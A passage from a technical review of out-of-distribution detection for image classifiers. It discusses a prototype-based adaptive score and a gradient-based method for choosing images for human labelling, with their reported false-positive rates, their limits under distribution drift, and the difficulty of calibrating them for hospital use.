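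The method first divides a batch of images into likely ID and likely OOD by each image's highest class probability, using the cut-off that best separates these scores into two groups. It then averages the features in each group to get the initial prototypes.

1. Measure each image's distances d_ID and d_OOD to the two prototypes, and compute the score 1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD).
2. Divide the batch into two groups by this score and leave out images unusually far from their group's prototype.
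3. Average the remaining features in each group, then move each prototype one-fifth of the way towards the new average.

An image at a distance of 3 from a layer's ID prototype and 9 from its OOD prototype scores 0.75 in that layer. The image's final score is the average of its scores across the layers. If fog changes the features of familiar vehicles, the ID prototype gradually moves toward the new features, whereas a Mahalanobis score would keep comparing them with those of clear images.

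The reported 40.15-point improvement comes from ImageNet with severe corruption of both the ID and OOD images. The average FPR at 95% TPR was 19.16%, compared with 59.31% for ODIN, the best existing detector by this measure. The FPR was below 9% on four of the five OOD sets but 69% on ImageNet-O. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average was 53%, compared with 54% for the best competitor, which had a higher AUROC.

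None of these figures is a guaranteed FPR. The evaluation used the true labels, which a deployed detector would not have, to find a 95%-TPR threshold in each batch. Lee and colleagues give no procedure for limiting the FPR.

Such a limit would be hard to add because the score changes with every batch. Suppose an OOD scan is at a distance of 6 from the ID prototype and 4 from the OOD prototype, so it scores 0.4. ID drift then moves the ID prototype to a distance of 4 from the scan, which raises the score to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector now accepts the scan. The OOD scans have not changed, but the FPR has risen because the score adapted to ID drift. Freezing the score for calibration would restore control of the FPR, but the score would no longer adapt continuously.

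The method also needs enough of both ID and OOD images. In a test with ImageNet and iNaturalist, the FPR at 95% TPR was 14% when half the images were ID, 23% when 80% were, and 69% when 90% were. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly reduced the FPR from 69% to 14%. With these changes, the FPR was 30% even when 99% of the images were ID. But a hospital would need some labels to assemble the balanced batches.

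Unequal ID and OOD shifts are a further risk. The method can tolerate some ID drift, since the AUROC was above 99% when the ID severity was moderate and the OOD severity mild. But a larger ID drift can make it fail completely, as the near-total reversal described earlier showed.

### Selecting images for human feedback

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to adapt both the classifier and the detector. The unlabelled data contain ordinary ID images, covariate-shifted images of known classes, and images of unknown classes. A person labels a small selection, assigning each shifted image to a known class and marking images of unknown classes as OOD.

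The method chooses images by their gradients, which show how training on an image would change the classifier. It finds the direction in which the gradients of the unlabelled images differ most from the average gradient of the original training data, then selects the images whose gradients lie furthest along it. With 100 labels, it selected 57 shifted images and 43 unknown ones. Choosing images near the boundary of the ID data instead gave only 6 unknown ones.

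In the 2024 version, Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and added noise to create the shifted images. Half of the unlabelled data were shifted images, and a tenth were images of unknown classes. With 1,000 labels and Textures as the unknown class, accuracy on the noisy images was 90%, compared with 75% for the original classifier. The FPR at 95% TPR was 4.9%, compared with 15% for the Mahalanobis score and 37% for SCONE, an earlier method for both kinds of shift. The FPR was 22% with 100 labels, and 9.5% when the 1,000 images to label were chosen at random.

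These results address covariate shift more directly than ASAT does, but mainly for the classifier. The training objective uses the labelled shifted images to train the classifier, while the detector's part contrasts the original ID images with the labelled unknown ones. The main results set the threshold for 95% TPR on ordinary ID images and report only classification accuracy for the shifted ones. They therefore don't measure how much TPR recovers under ID drift, because a classifier could label 90% of the noisy images correctly while the detector rejected many of them.

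Bai and colleagues do not guarantee the FPR either. Their theorem bounds the classifier's error on shifted images, and they set their detector's threshold using ID data. The FPR was 4.9% in one experiment, but it could be higher with a different kind of OOD image.

The labels selected for training cannot be used to estimate the FPR reliably. The method always picks the most extreme images, so the others have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the sample representative. A hospital could use the trained detector as a fixed score and calibrate it with FSAT, after the usual wait for a first threshold.
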